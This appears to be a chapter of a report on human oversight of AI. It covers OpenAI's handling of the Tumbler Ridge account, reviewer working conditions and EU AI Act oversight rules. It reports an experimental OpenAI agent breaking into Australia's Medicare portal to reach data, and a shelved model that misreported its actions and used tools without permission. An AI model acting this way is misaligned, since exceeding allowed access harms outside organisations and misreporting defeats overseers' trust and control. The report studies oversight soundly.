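Canadian authorities say an 18-year-old killed eight people in British Columbia in February 2026, six of them at a school in Tumbler Ridge, and then killed herself. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her ChatGPT account eight months before the killings. According to one of the lawsuits, they flagged it for "gun violence activity and planning".

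About a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to alert the police about a user, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town OpenAI failed to alert police* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI banned the user's account but didn't call the police, because the activity didn't meet its criteria for an imminent threat. The user opened a second account, and OpenAI says it learned of this only after the attack.

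Accounts differ on who decided not to call the police. Fortune's summary of the Journal's report suggests that the staff did, while The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* attributes the decision to management. In complaints filed in September, people who were at the school allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the police, but that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy, overruled them.

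Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, disputes this. He told Bond that the head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, had no part in the decision, that the investigators report to Kwon himself, and that public relations played no role. His statement doesn't settle who made the decision or whether the investigators recommended a call.

The right remedy depends on that missing fact. If managers overruled the investigators, the investigators needed more authority. If the staff concluded that this user didn't meet a rule requiring an imminent threat, OpenAI needed a different rule, and more authority wouldn't have helped. In either case, employees could ban the account, but banning it didn't warn anyone in Tumbler Ridge.

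It's also hard to judge the rule from one terrible case. A company that reported everyone who described gun violence would send the police to the homes of novelists and people who were only venting. To know whether the threshold was too high, someone would have to find out what happened to the other users OpenAI considered reporting.

Altman apologised to the town in April 2026. OpenAI said it had strengthened its safeguards, and published its rule for when to notify the police, which covers imminent and credible threats. The company hadn't reported the account in June 2025 because it saw no imminent threat, so the rule doesn't show that it would report the same account today.

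### The Medicare portal breach

An incident at OpenAI in June 2026 shows how employees escalate a serious discovery, although it involved an experimental model that the company was testing and never meant to release. OpenAI had asked the model to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the Australian state of Victoria. When the model had trouble finding the figures, it broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own, according to the company statement in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the model had read anyone's medical records.

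The dates below are in Australian time and come mostly from government emails and text messages, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* summarises.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal at about 4 or 5 a.m. | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
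| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness, informs Australia's cyber intelligence service and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI's staff discovered the breach while reviewing old training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face break-in. The company didn't tell anyone in Australia for another four weeks. Kwon gave a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney two reasons for the delay. The company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Staff had also seen the breach as "a technical situation" and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. They wrote to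 a public tip-off inbox that the agency checked once a day.

The people who found this problem couldn't have fixed all of it, however much authority they had at OpenAI. They could restrict their own agents, but only Services Australia could close the security hole in its portal, and until it did, somebody else might have used it. The agency's own employees weren't especially quick either. They rated the breach as low impact, and the news took nine days from OpenAI's email to reach the prime minister's office.

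Even after four weeks of fact-finding, OpenAI wrote in the email that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but it later stated that the model had retrieved some. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had learned it was "better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He also said that the company had since reported another breach, in New South Wales, within 48 hours. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the inquiry that his company would have notified the government within days, but this is untested because Anthropic had found no such breach in Australia.

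### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of the researchers' objections. It had planned to launch the model in October. Astra was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but in internal tests it wasn't always honest about what it had done, according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. It also went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model didn't quite meet the company's bar for safety and alignment.

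OpenAI announced this the day before its annual developer conference, where it has often launched new products, so the decision probably had a commercial cost. It hasn't said who made the decision or how long the argument took. Saying no was also easier than in April 2025, because OpenAI's agents had spent the summer breaking into other organisations' systems and Altman had just agreed publicly that the industry should slow down.

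Employees raised concerns before both the GPT-4o update in 2025 and GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026. The company overrode the first group and followed the second, so their being employees can't explain the difference. The 2025 testers had a feeling but no measurement to support it. The 2026 researchers had test results showing that the new model was worse than the old one in two specific ways, and the company had a standard to compare those results with.

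Shelving the model therefore doesn't fully test OpenAI's promise to block a launch on its testers' judgement alone. A full test would require a case in which the experts are uneasy but every score looks good.

All four cases come from OpenAI, and the public knows about them only because something went wrong or the company made an announcement. They show that an employee can be right about a problem and still have no say in what happens next, but they don't show how a vendor's staff would have fared.

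### Three lines and an internal audit function

Other industries also have managers who profit from a product and must judge its risks. Many large companies handle this conflict with the three lines model of the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body. The first line is the operating teams, which build and run the product and manage its everyday risks. The second line is the risk specialists, who advise those teams, monitor them and challenge their decisions. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board of directors.

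In the lithium case, the engineers who train the chatbot and the reviewers who read flagged chats would belong to the first line. Risk specialists in the second line would ask whether the review guidelines covered the main dangers. An internal auditor, who wouldn't read the daily queue, would ask why reviewers had approved six dangerous replies out of 500, who had signed off on guidelines that left out drug interactions, and whether anyone had told the board.

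Jonas Schuett, a researcher in AI governance, argues that developers of the most advanced models need an internal audit function of this kind. A board learns about risks mainly from the executives it is supposed to supervise, who may not know that a safeguard is failing or may prefer not to say so. Auditors who are independent of the executives can tell the board directly. Schuett adds that they could identify ineffective risk management and serve as a contact for whistleblowers, though he accepts that this may not be enough. Raji and colleagues propose auditing a single product throughout its development, whereas Schuett's auditors would examine how the whole company manages risk.

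An internal audit in early 2025 could have found that OpenAI's staff were worried about sycophancy but had no launch test for it, and that there was no rule for how much the expert testers' opinions counted in the launch decision. The board could then have demanded changes before April. An audit that began in the week of the launch would have been too late, because audits take more than a week.

The Tumbler Ridge decision left more time. If investigators and managers did disagree, auditors who read all such disagreements once a quarter would have had at least two chances to question the decision before the attack. They would have needed to read every one, because a random sample of a tenth would probably have missed it. Reporting to the board would also matter, because the plaintiffs allege that Altman himself ratified the decision. If he did, an auditor who reported to him as chief executive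 would have had to criticise her own boss.

In the Medicare case, auditors could have asked in advance how OpenAI would notify outsiders if one of its agents broke into their computers. The question might have seemed far-fetched in May, but it was obvious after the Hugging Face break-in in July, a month before OpenAI recorded the Medicare breach.

Internal auditors have no power to stop anything, and a board can ignore their report. They are also employees, with much the same reasons as their colleagues to agree with the company. Reporting to the board protects them from an angry executive but not from a board that wants to ship the product.

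### The power to stop

Stop authority is the power to halt a release, a feature or a running model without permission from the people who want it to continue. Michigan Medicine, for example, could switch off its sepsis alert without asking Epic. A developer that grants stop authority has to decide who may stop what, how long a stop lasts and who can lift it.

For GPT-4o, a hold of a few days would have been enough. Any two expert testers might have the right to delay an update for three days while they work out what is bothering them and write a test for it. The head of safety would then decide whether to launch and give written reasons. Whoever is in charge of the launch shouldn't be able to lift the hold.

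Managers would have to accept that most holds would delay sound updates. In the invented example of 1,000 updates, 84 per cent of the updates that worried the testers were sound. If a company counted each needless hold against the tester who asked for it, testers would soon stop asking for holds.

In the Medicare case, a stop would have had to be much faster. The agent entered the portal between about 11 a.m. and noon on a Thursday, San Francisco time, when plenty of people were at work but nobody was watching. According to IT-Online, OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the activity and paged staff for an urgent review. That would protect the next portal only if the person who answers the page can stop the agent immediately. If that person has to reach a manager first, the agent may have finished by the time the manager calls back.

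Giving staff more authority to stop the system would have done little in the Tumbler Ridge case, where they had already banned the account. They needed permission to tell somebody outside the company. A developer could let its senior investigator refer a case to the police after consulting one lawyer. Managers could review the decision afterwards but not veto it. This would lead to more mistaken referrals, which would harm users who had done nothing wrong.

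### Deadlines for escalation

An escalation deadline limits how long a case can wait at one level before it moves up. If OpenAI had followed a 48-hour rule for telling affected organisations, Services Australia would have heard by 14 August, 27 days sooner than it did. But only better monitoring could have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach.

Besides a deadline, a notice needs the right recipient. Services Australia's staff took almost 36 hours to notice the email, and an earlier email to the same inbox might have gone unnoticed for just as long. A phone call to the agency's head of security would have been quicker. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations about its agents' behaviour, so it would make sense to prepare a short standard notice covering what is known, what isn't, and when the next update will come.

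OpenAI published a framework for reporting such incidents to the public on 16 September, six days after it emailed Services Australia. Cases that affect a third party go on a "Slow Track", for which the company intends to publish a first notice "as soon as possible", according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. There is good reason not to publicise a weakness before its owner has repaired it, since attackers can read the notice too. That reason doesn't apply to privately warning the owner, who can't repair a weakness without knowing about it. In November the Australian government said it would make AI companies report such incidents, which they had until then done at their discretion, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

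OpenAI did reach a decision about the Tumbler Ridge account, so speed doesn't seem to have been the main difficulty. For cases like that, a deadline matters mostly for what happens if people still disagree when it expires. Anyone who opposes a referral can win by waiting if the case then closes. Sending it to an outside specialist in threat assessment would instead require them to justify closing it to someone with no stake in the company's reputation.

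For GPT-4o, no deadline would have helped before the launch, because the people in charge had already heard the testers' concerns and gave more weight to the users' ratings.

### Protected reporting

Protected reporting lets employees take a concern past their managers to the board, an internal auditor or a public authority without being punished. It is useful when an employee knows about a problem and their managers won't act.

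That could describe OpenAI in August 2026. An employee who thought Services Australia should hear about the breach at once could have used a protected channel to tell the board or the agency itself. In the Tumbler Ridge case, an investigator who disagreed with the decision could have asked the board to review it, although the channel wouldn't necessarily have allowed her to give a user's private chats to the police. A protected channel would have been of little use to the GPT-4o testers, because they had already told the people who ran the launch, and a feeling that a model is slightly off would give a regulator little to act on.

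People also have to trust that the policy will protect them. Balesni and Korbak believe OpenAI dismissed them over their contact with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, but a colleague who shares their belief may keep quiet regardless of the policy.

Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, doubts that companies can solve this themselves. He told Bond that only people who profit from the product examine the safety systems, and he wants an independent authority to oversee the companies. His criticism applies to all three lines, because the board that receives the auditors' reports is also responsible for the company's income. It applies less to outside evaluators who refuse payment, as METR does.

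### What vendor staff can do

A vendor's reviewer can usually give a verdict, add a comment and escalate the case to a team lead. Content moderators can also take down a post, and the agents that Waymo's vendors employ can respond to a car's request for help, though Waymo's senior emergency team handles collisions. None of these actions changes the model, so vendor reviewers who notice a chatbot repeating a mistake generally have to rely on someone at the client reading their comments.

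A warning can get lost at each step between the reviewer and a decision. The lithium case took three handovers to get from the reviewer to the safety manager. If nine out of ten real problems were passed on at each handover, 73 per cent would reach the safety manager. If the reviewer could write directly to the pharmacist, there would be only two handovers, and 81 per cent would reach her.

The client can use the contract to give outsourced reviewers some power over the system. It can give them a direct line to its safety manager, let two of them put a temporary hold on a type of reply, and agree not to mark down anyone for escalating too often. It can also withhold all of this from its own employees. The GPT-4o testers were experienced model designers on OpenAI's staff, but they had no more power over the launch than a vendor's reviewer has over a chatbot.

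Employees do have an informal advantage. A tester who works in the same building as the head of safety can tell her in person what felt wrong and return the next day with an example. An outsourced reviewer in Nairobi doesn't have that access, and her team lead may not want to annoy the client by raising the problem. This may well make employees more effective on average, but nobody has measured it, and none of the four cases includes a vendor's reviewer for comparison.

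### Whether outsiders object more freely

The opposite argument is that outsiders can speak more bluntly because they have less to lose. An employee who tries to stop a launch may risk her salary, her company shares and her friendships at work. The kidney specialist who reviews replies for six hours a month risks losing $1,500 a month, but she would still have her hospital job.

The argument works for her but not for most vendor staff. A full-time Sama worker in Nairobi depends almost completely on one client, as more than 1,000 people found when Meta ended its work there. That worker may have more to lose than an engineer in San Francisco, who could probably find another job within weeks. How freely people object depends on how easily they could replace their income, which varies as much among outsiders as among employees.

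A developer can still ignore an outsider who objects freely. If the kidney specialist had tested GPT-4o and disliked it, OpenAI could have set her opinion aside, as it did with its own experts, and she would have been even less likely to hear why. Her independence would be more useful if the developer had to answer each serious objection in writing before launching a system, and if its internal auditors could read both the objection and the answer.

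## Confidentiality, working conditions and staff turnover

Reviewers' working conditions can affect how well they oversee a system. A reviewer who has five minutes for each case, doesn't know what the client will do with her verdict and could lose her job next week may miss problems, or notice them and keep quiet. Vendors' staff often describe such conditions, though in-house reviewers can face some of them too.

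### Meta's glasses and the reviewers in Nairobi

Meta's Ray-Ban glasses have a camera and an AI assistant. When a user says "Hey Meta, what kind of plant is this?", the glasses capture an image for the assistant to interpret. UploadVR explains that the glasses sometimes mistake other speech for "Hey Meta" and capture an image the user did not request. In the United States and Canada, a continuous conversation feature can also capture video clips. Human reviewers see some of this material, and until early 2026 some of them worked for Sama in Nairobi.

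Their main job was to label footage so that Meta's models could learn to interpret what the glasses see, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw what its glasses*. They also read transcripts of conversations with Meta's assistant to check that its answers were accurate, Digital Trends reports. This second job is closer to oversight because people were already using the assistant, although it isn't clear whether Meta used the checks to correct it.

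In February 2026 two Swedish newspapers, Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten, published an investigation into this work. They had spoken to more than 30 Sama employees, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). The workers described footage of people undressing, using the toilet and having sex, and some videos showed bank card details. Some workers thought the people in the videos might not have realised the glasses were recording, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta Cuts Off 1,000 Kenyan Contractors After They Reportedly Saw People Have*.

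Meta replied that photos and videos are private to users and that people review them with users' consent, to improve its services. This statement appears in *Εταιρεία στην Κένυα που συνεργάζεται με τη Meta απολύει πάνω από 1.000*, the Greek outlet LiFO's summary of the Guardian's reporting. Fortune (2026) also says the footage came from users who had opted into sharing data for AI training, but it describes a US federal lawsuit that accuses Meta of hiding the human review. The owner's consent also doesn't cover guests who walk into view.

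The workers had found a fault in a product on sale. An engineer who saw only a count of accidental recordings wouldn't have known that some showed people in the bathroom. The finding was valuable for oversight, even though Meta was mostly paying for labels. It isn't clear whether any of the workers raised it with Sama or Meta before talking to journalists.

Grace, the former Sama worker who described her night shifts to Arends, says Meta emptied all the work queues around midnight on the day the investigation appeared, and Sama then started looking for the people who had talked. She remembers the warning as "if we find you, we are going to deal with you". Neither company answered Arends's request for comment. LiFO dates Meta's suspension of the work to March, so the exact sequence is uncertain.

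On 31 March, Kenya's data protection commissioner confirmed an investigation into the glasses, according to HapaKenya (2026). Meta then ended the contract, and on 16 April Sama gave redundancy notices to 1,108 workers. Sama had tried to persuade Meta to preserve the jobs, according to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* (2026). The Oversight Lab, a group supporting the workers, says they got six days' notice.

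The parties explain the end of the contract differently. Meta said that Sama "don't meet our standards". According to NDTV, Sama said it had consistently met the standards for operations, security and quality, and that nobody had notified it of any failure. Grace says managers told the staff that the newspaper investigation was the reason. Meta's account and hers may describe the same event, because a client could well consider it a security failure when workers discuss its users' footage with reporters. No published evidence settles whether Meta had other complaints.

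Whatever Meta's motive, more than 1,000 people lost their jobs within two months of the disclosure. Reviewers at other vendors have seen this, so they have good reason to say nothing if they notice a similar fault in another product.

Sama promised its former staff counselling and help with the transition, and said it would continue its data annotation and model evaluation work. By November it was winding down and selling its assets, according to a letter to its creditors that Perrigo (2026) reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*. Any other client that still relied on Sama's reviewers would have had to replace them, even if it was satisfied with their work.

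### What reviewers don't know and can't ask

Meta's arrangement with Sama was fairly simple, with one client and one vendor, but many arrangements have more layers. In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, a March 2026 report for the Dutch research centre SOMO, Silva found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 intermediaries for data work. Amazon appears to use 18 of them, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. Silva relied on public sources, so the true numbers are probably higher. Most of the work is annotation, but she notes that data workers increasingly test chatbots after release.

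The fullest account of such work in the United States is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the advocacy group TechEquity and AWU-CWA, a union of Google workers and contractors. They surveyed 160 data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. The respondents worked for 28 vendors as annotators, content moderators and evaluators of AI systems. The two organisations recruited them through social media and workers' networks, so people with complaints may be overrepresented. Both organisations also campaign for better conditions.

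One vendor in the survey, GlobalLogic, supplies people who rate Google's AI products. It employs some of these raters directly and gets others through at least seven staffing firms. If a rater at one of those firms has a question about Google's rules, she may have to send it through her own employer and then GlobalLogic before it reaches Google.

Some workers don't know what their work is for. One labelled satellite images and wondered what the client would do with them. In 2019 Facebook paid contractors to transcribe users' audio chats without telling the contractors how it had obtained the recordings, according to Fortune (2025). Facebook said those users had opted in, and it paused the practice. A transcriber can do accurate work without knowing where the material came from or what it is for, but an overseer often needs to know. If the reviewer in the lithium case had thought the chat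 was an invented training example, she would have had no reason to hurry, even though a real woman might have been about to take the tablets.

Respondents also complained about their training. Forty-six per cent said that, several times a week or more, they got tasks for which they lacked adequate training. The survey's headline figure, that 87 per cent regularly get such tasks, counts everyone who didn't answer "never", including many who got them only about once a month. Only 14 per cent found the standards for keeping their jobs completely clear.

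The client's instructions sometimes cause reviewers' mistakes. Google used to encourage raters of its Gemini chatbot to pass on answers that needed expertise they lacked, but in late 2024 it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood instead. A rater with no medical training would have escalated the ibuprofen reply under the earlier rule. After the change, she might have rated only its grammar and politeness, which were excellent. Google's own employees would have made the same mistake under the same rule.

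Knowledgeable raters catch serious errors. One worker at a GlobalLogic subcontractor recognised that a model's output was wrong to suggest ginkgo could control tardive dyskinesia, a movement disorder. A colleague without that knowledge might have had trouble checking the claim. Andrew Lauzon, a senior rater at GlobalLogic, says managers told raters to ask Gemini when they didn't know something, because independent research took too long. A rater who does this may be checking an error with the same model that made it.

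### Too little time to review

About 69 per cent of the survey's respondents work to an "average estimated time", a target for how long each task should take. More than half of these workers said the target was often too short for accurate work. A third skipped or escalated tasks every week because of the target. Skipping a task is better than guessing if someone else then reviews it properly, but a second reviewer with the same target may skip it too.

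A worker at the vendor Telus who had to check YouTube videos for rule violations gives the example of a three-hour video with a target of five minutes. At normal speed, she could watch less than 3 per cent of it in that time. She says that if she took ten minutes, she would get paid for five. A client who received her verdict might reasonably assume that someone had checked the whole video.

The pressure can come from competition between vendors. One worker recalled a manager of Google rating projects warning staff, before the firm had won the project, "You better get your times down or you won't have a job". Silva reports that a single technology company can account for 14 to 48 per cent of an intermediary's revenue, which makes it hard for the intermediary to tell that client its targets are too tight.

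AWU-CWA and TechEquity asked people about their work but didn't check its accuracy, and Silva didn't check it either. Their evidence that short time targets cause errors is therefore the judgement of the people doing the work. That judgement is consistent with Zaicev's experience in Dublin and with the timed reading task that Wen and colleagues set, but other things besides time differed in both cases, so neither isolates the effect of time.

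A developer could measure how time limits affect reviewers' accuracy by planting errors in replies and randomly giving reviewers two, five or ten minutes for each reply. If accuracy stopped improving after five minutes, the developer would have grounds for a five-minute target. If accuracy kept rising, the developer would know how many errors reviewers were missing because of that target. It could test the effect of pay in the same way.

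### Fear of reporting a problem

Reviewers may also hesitate to report what they see. In the American survey, 31 per cent had experienced a suspension, and 88 per cent of those were not paid during it. A former worker for Outlier was suspended for three months, got what looked like an automated reply from the support team, and returned only because a manager intervened. Workers who aren't told why they lost access may suspect that a complaint contributed to it.

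Some cases give workers better grounds for that fear. Silva cites media reports from September 2025 that GlobalLogic dismissed raters after they raised concerns about pay and conditions. News Ghana's *Meta Ends Sama Contract, Leaving Over 1,100 Kenyan Workers Jobless* reports that 185 former content moderators in Kenya are suing Sama and Meta, alleging that they were illegally dismissed and blacklisted from similar jobs. The courts haven't decided whether those claims are true, but Kenya's Court of Appeal has ruled that the moderators can sue Meta there.

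Non-disclosure agreements make the problem worse. They have a legitimate use, since reviewers read private conversations and see unreleased products. But a worker who has signed a broad agreement may not know whether she can report a dangerous fault to a regulator, or even describe her job to another employer. Equidem (2025), a labour rights organisation that interviewed more than 200 delivery riders and data workers, wants governments to stop companies from using such agreements to silence complaints of abuse.

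Amazon recommends vendors to its cloud customers after screening them for cybersecurity and checking that their employees sign non-disclosure agreements. Silva found no sign that this screening covers labour conditions, though Amazon told her its supplier standards require safe workplaces and respectful treatment. A customer who chooses a vendor from Amazon's list may still not know whether its staff can safely report a problem.

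### Knowledge that leaves with the staff

The American respondents had worked for their current employer for a median of one year, and only 21 per cent had stayed more than three. They were still employed there, so these figures don't show how long people typically stay before leaving. If a vendor's headcount were steady and everyone stayed equally long, a median of one year so far would imply that each person stays for two years. In a growing industry, many workers are new simply because vendors have just hired them.

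A simple model shows roughly how much turnover matters. Suppose a reviewer misses 40 per cent of the faults she encounters during her first three months, while she learns the system, and 20 per cent after that. Suppose also that reviewers leave at different times and the vendor replaces each one immediately.

| How long reviewers stay | Share still learning | Faults the team misses |
|---|---|---|
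| Two years | 12.5% | 22.5% |
| One year | 25% | 25% |
| Six months | 50% | 30% |
| The whole team leaves at once | 100% at first | 40% at first |

Staggered departures do fairly little damage in this model unless people leave very quickly. Replacing everyone at once nearly doubles the share of faults the team misses, and the new reviewers have no experienced colleagues to ask. The three-month learning period and the error rates are invented, and a harder job would take longer to learn.

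Clients sometimes replace whole teams. In 2024 Google ended its contract with the vendor Appen, whose workers had helped train the model that became Gemini, and moved the work to new suppliers. Google accounted for about 30 per cent of Appen's revenue. Appen cut costs by $13.5 million and laid off at least 100 direct employees, but Silva couldn't establish how many contractors lost work. The workers on the project had won a pay rise from $10 to $14.50 an hour the year before. Google said it ended the contract to improve efficiency. No published evidence proves that the pay rise was the reason, but other vendors may have concluded that it was.

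When Meta left Nairobi, it lost people who had been there much longer than a year, including Grace, who had worked for Sama for more than a decade. She and her colleagues used Meta's software, so Meta presumably kept the labels and the written instructions. It would not have kept what the workers had learned but never written down, such as which kinds of accidental recording turned up most often.

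A client can limit this loss by overlapping the old and new teams for a month and asking departing reviewers to explain their hardest cases. That takes planning and is impossible if the client empties the queues overnight.

### User data and company secrets

Every reviewer who can read a private conversation can also leak it, and a vendor adds another company whose staff and computers the developer has to trust. In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed support workers outside the United States to copy customers' personal data, so that they could pose as Coinbase and trick customers into handing over their money. Some of those workers were at TaskUs, an outsourcing firm. Low-paid reviewers of chatbot conversations would be an equally obvious target for bribery.

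A developer can remove names, addresses and account numbers before a reviewer sees a chat. This usually makes stolen chats less valuable without making the review worse. Removing medical details is riskier. If software had deleted the word "lithium", the ibuprofen reply would have looked safe even to a pharmacist. Reviewers of health conversations need to see sensitive facts, so the developer has to rely more on other protections, such as limiting each reviewer to the cases in her queue and recording which ones she opens.

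The workers in Nairobi disclosed what they had seen in order to warn the public, whereas a bribed support worker sells data to people who will use it against customers. A confidentiality rule that treats both kinds of disclosure alike discourages reports the developer needs. The developer's contract with a vendor could forbid staff to copy user data but expressly allow them to describe a fault to the developer's privacy team or a data protection authority.

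Vendors also learn their clients' secrets. Guidelines for reviewers reveal which faults worry a developer, and the tasks it sends may reveal what it plans to launch. In June 2025 Meta announced that it would buy 49 per cent of Scale AI, which also worked for Meta's competitors. Google quickly cut ties with Scale, reportedly to stop Meta from learning its strategy, priorities and data. Google had reportedly provided $150 million, around 20 per cent of Scale's income. OpenAI was also phasing out its work with Scale, according to *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (Metz, 2025).

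A month later Scale announced cuts that affected 200 employees and 500 contractors. Scale told SOMO that it remains independent and that no evidence links Meta's investment to contributors' earnings or opportunities. But Google's departure shows a drawback of sharing a vendor. Serving several developers lets a vendor afford rare specialists, but it also gives the vendor information that those developers want to keep from one another.

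Employees also leak confidential information. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, released internal documents that showed the company's leaders often putting growth ahead of privacy and safety. A vendor's reviewer probably could not have seen those documents. Bringing reviewers in-house means fewer companies hold users' data, but it may let each reviewer see more of the company's secrets.

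### Disturbing material

Reviewers who look for dangerous conversations spend much of their time reading about suicide, violence and abuse. The most serious claims of harm come from content moderation. In one Kenyan case, according to LiFO, 140 people who had moderated Facebook posts for Sama said the work had caused severe mental health problems, including post-traumatic stress, depression and anxiety. Ngugi (2026), in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*, reported that the dispute over who is responsible was still unresolved in November 2026.

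These claims show that the harm can be serious, but not how common it is. People who have suffered are more likely to join a lawsuit than colleagues who haven't, and the moderators saw violent images as well as text. To estimate the risk for chatbot reviewers, researchers would have to assess them before they start the job and again a year later, and compare them with people in the same office who review harmless material. Without that comparison, low pay or night shifts could account for some of the distress.

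The American survey provides more evidence about support than about illness. Sixty-two per cent of workers said their employer offered no mental health services. About a fifth could use online therapy, 11 per cent had paid time for their wellbeing, and only 1 per cent had a cap on the hours they spent on sensitive material. Most respondents said they could refuse such material or change projects, but 11 per cent believed they would lose their jobs if they didn't sign a consent form. One Telus worker thought there might be no other tasks for her if she opted out.

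Support also has to be confidential. Sama offered counsellors in Nairobi, but Grace says the counsellors ate lunch with senior managers. A worker who feared Sama was hunting for leakers might not have told them much.

Distress can also make oversight worse. One respondent with complex post-traumatic stress disorder said the worst part was having to stay silent and keep working for fear of dismissal. A reviewer in that state may rush through the messages that most need attention. Sterz and colleagues would say that she had lost some self-control, as they define it, through no fault of her own.

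Tahlia Kirk, a technical writer at Accenture, suggests limiting jobs with sensitive content to between six months and a year, then moving people to other work at the same pay. This would protect reviewers but also remove them just as they become good at the job. Capping the hours they spend on such content each week might be a better compromise. If a developer has 400 hours of distressing conversations to review each week, ten people could read them full time, or 40 people could read them for ten hours each and spend the other 30 hours checking links or translations. The second arrangement needs more training and enough other work to fill the week, but it keeps experienced reviewers on the team.

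### What direct employment would change

Joan Kinyua, who leads Kenya's Data Labelers Association, told Arends that people who worked directly for Meta would be well paid and protected from the harms of the job. Direct employment would remove some problems. Reviewers would know which company they were working for, questions would pass through fewer firms, and a rival couldn't buy a stake in their employer without the developer knowing. The developer also couldn't dismiss a whole team by cancelling a contract with another company.

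A developer that moved the work from a vendor to its own staff could still make them redundant, as xAI did with its own generalist tutors. It could also set the same five-minute target and hunt for employees who talked to the press. The distressing conversations would remain, and would harm the developer's staff instead of the vendor's. Those staff might have better insurance, since only 23 per cent of the American respondents had health cover through their employer, but insurance mostly pays for treatment after the harm is done.

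A contract can require many of the same improvements. In 2024, Accenture workers on Google's help pages won a union agreement with 30 days' notice of layoffs, six weeks of severance pay and a ban on software that tracks keystrokes. A developer could ask a vendor for similar terms, along with a minimum reading time and a cap on hours spent on distressing material. The developer would have to pay for these terms and check that the vendor complied.

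Vendors' promises alone are weak protection. Fairwork, a research project that rates digital labour platforms, scored four of the companies on SOMO's list, all below 5 out of 10. Only two guaranteed the minimum wage, and none guaranteed a living wage. Appen told SOMO it has since introduced pay rates at or above the local minimum and offers wellness services to people on sensitive projects. Scale called Fairwork's assessment too subjective and said its safeguards keep earnings at or above the minimum.

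Some workers would also lose flexibility they rely on if developers replaced vendors' remote jobs with office jobs. About a third of the American respondents reported a disability, and several said they could hold a job only because they could work from home on a flexible schedule. They wanted better pay and clearer rules, and a developer could provide both while letting them work from home.

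## What the law requires of the people who oversee

The European Union's AI Act, California's privacy regulations and American banking guidance each call for the people who oversee an AI system to have some mix of knowledge and authority, and none requires them to be employees. The three differ mainly in who has to appoint the overseers and what happens to a company whose overseers can't do the job.

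### Which systems the EU rules cover, and when

The AI Act requires human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk. Software that filters job applications is high-risk (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026, *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*), and so are many medical devices that use AI. A general chatbot usually isn't, because the classification depends on the developer's intended use. The oversight rules would therefore probably not have protected the woman on lithium. She also wasn't a deployer, because the Act applies that term only to professional users.

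Companies don't have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them shortly before the main group was due to take effect. Negotiators reached the political deal behind it in May, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, reports that the amendment came into force on 27 July and delayed the requirements by 16 months for one group of systems and 12 months for the other.

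| High-risk systems | Examples | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems (Annex III of the Act) | Hiring, education, biometrics, border control | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that EU safety law already covers (Annex I) | Medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Until December 2027, the AI Act does not require an employer to appoint anyone to oversee software that ranks applicants. European data protection law already calls for "meaningful" human intervention in some automated decisions, according to Andrews in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*.

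### What the developer has to build

Article 14 requires the provider, the Act's word for the developer, to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. *EU AI Act human oversight*, an explanatory guide, notes that the final law lists five abilities the overseers must have, while the Commission's 2021 proposal covered less. The Omnibus changed the timing but not this wording, which *Article 14*, a page that reproduces the text, describes as unchanged since adoption.

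The hiring example from Gaube and colleagues, in which software scores video interviews, shows what each ability might mean in practice.

| What the overseer must be able to do | In the hiring example |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it | Know that poor sound causes transcription errors, and see how good the sound was |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Notice the temptation to trust a score because the software produced it |
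| Interpret the output correctly | Know that 40 out of 100 is a prediction of fit, not a test mark |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Invite an applicant with a low score |
| Intervene in the system or stop it safely | Switch off the scoring module |

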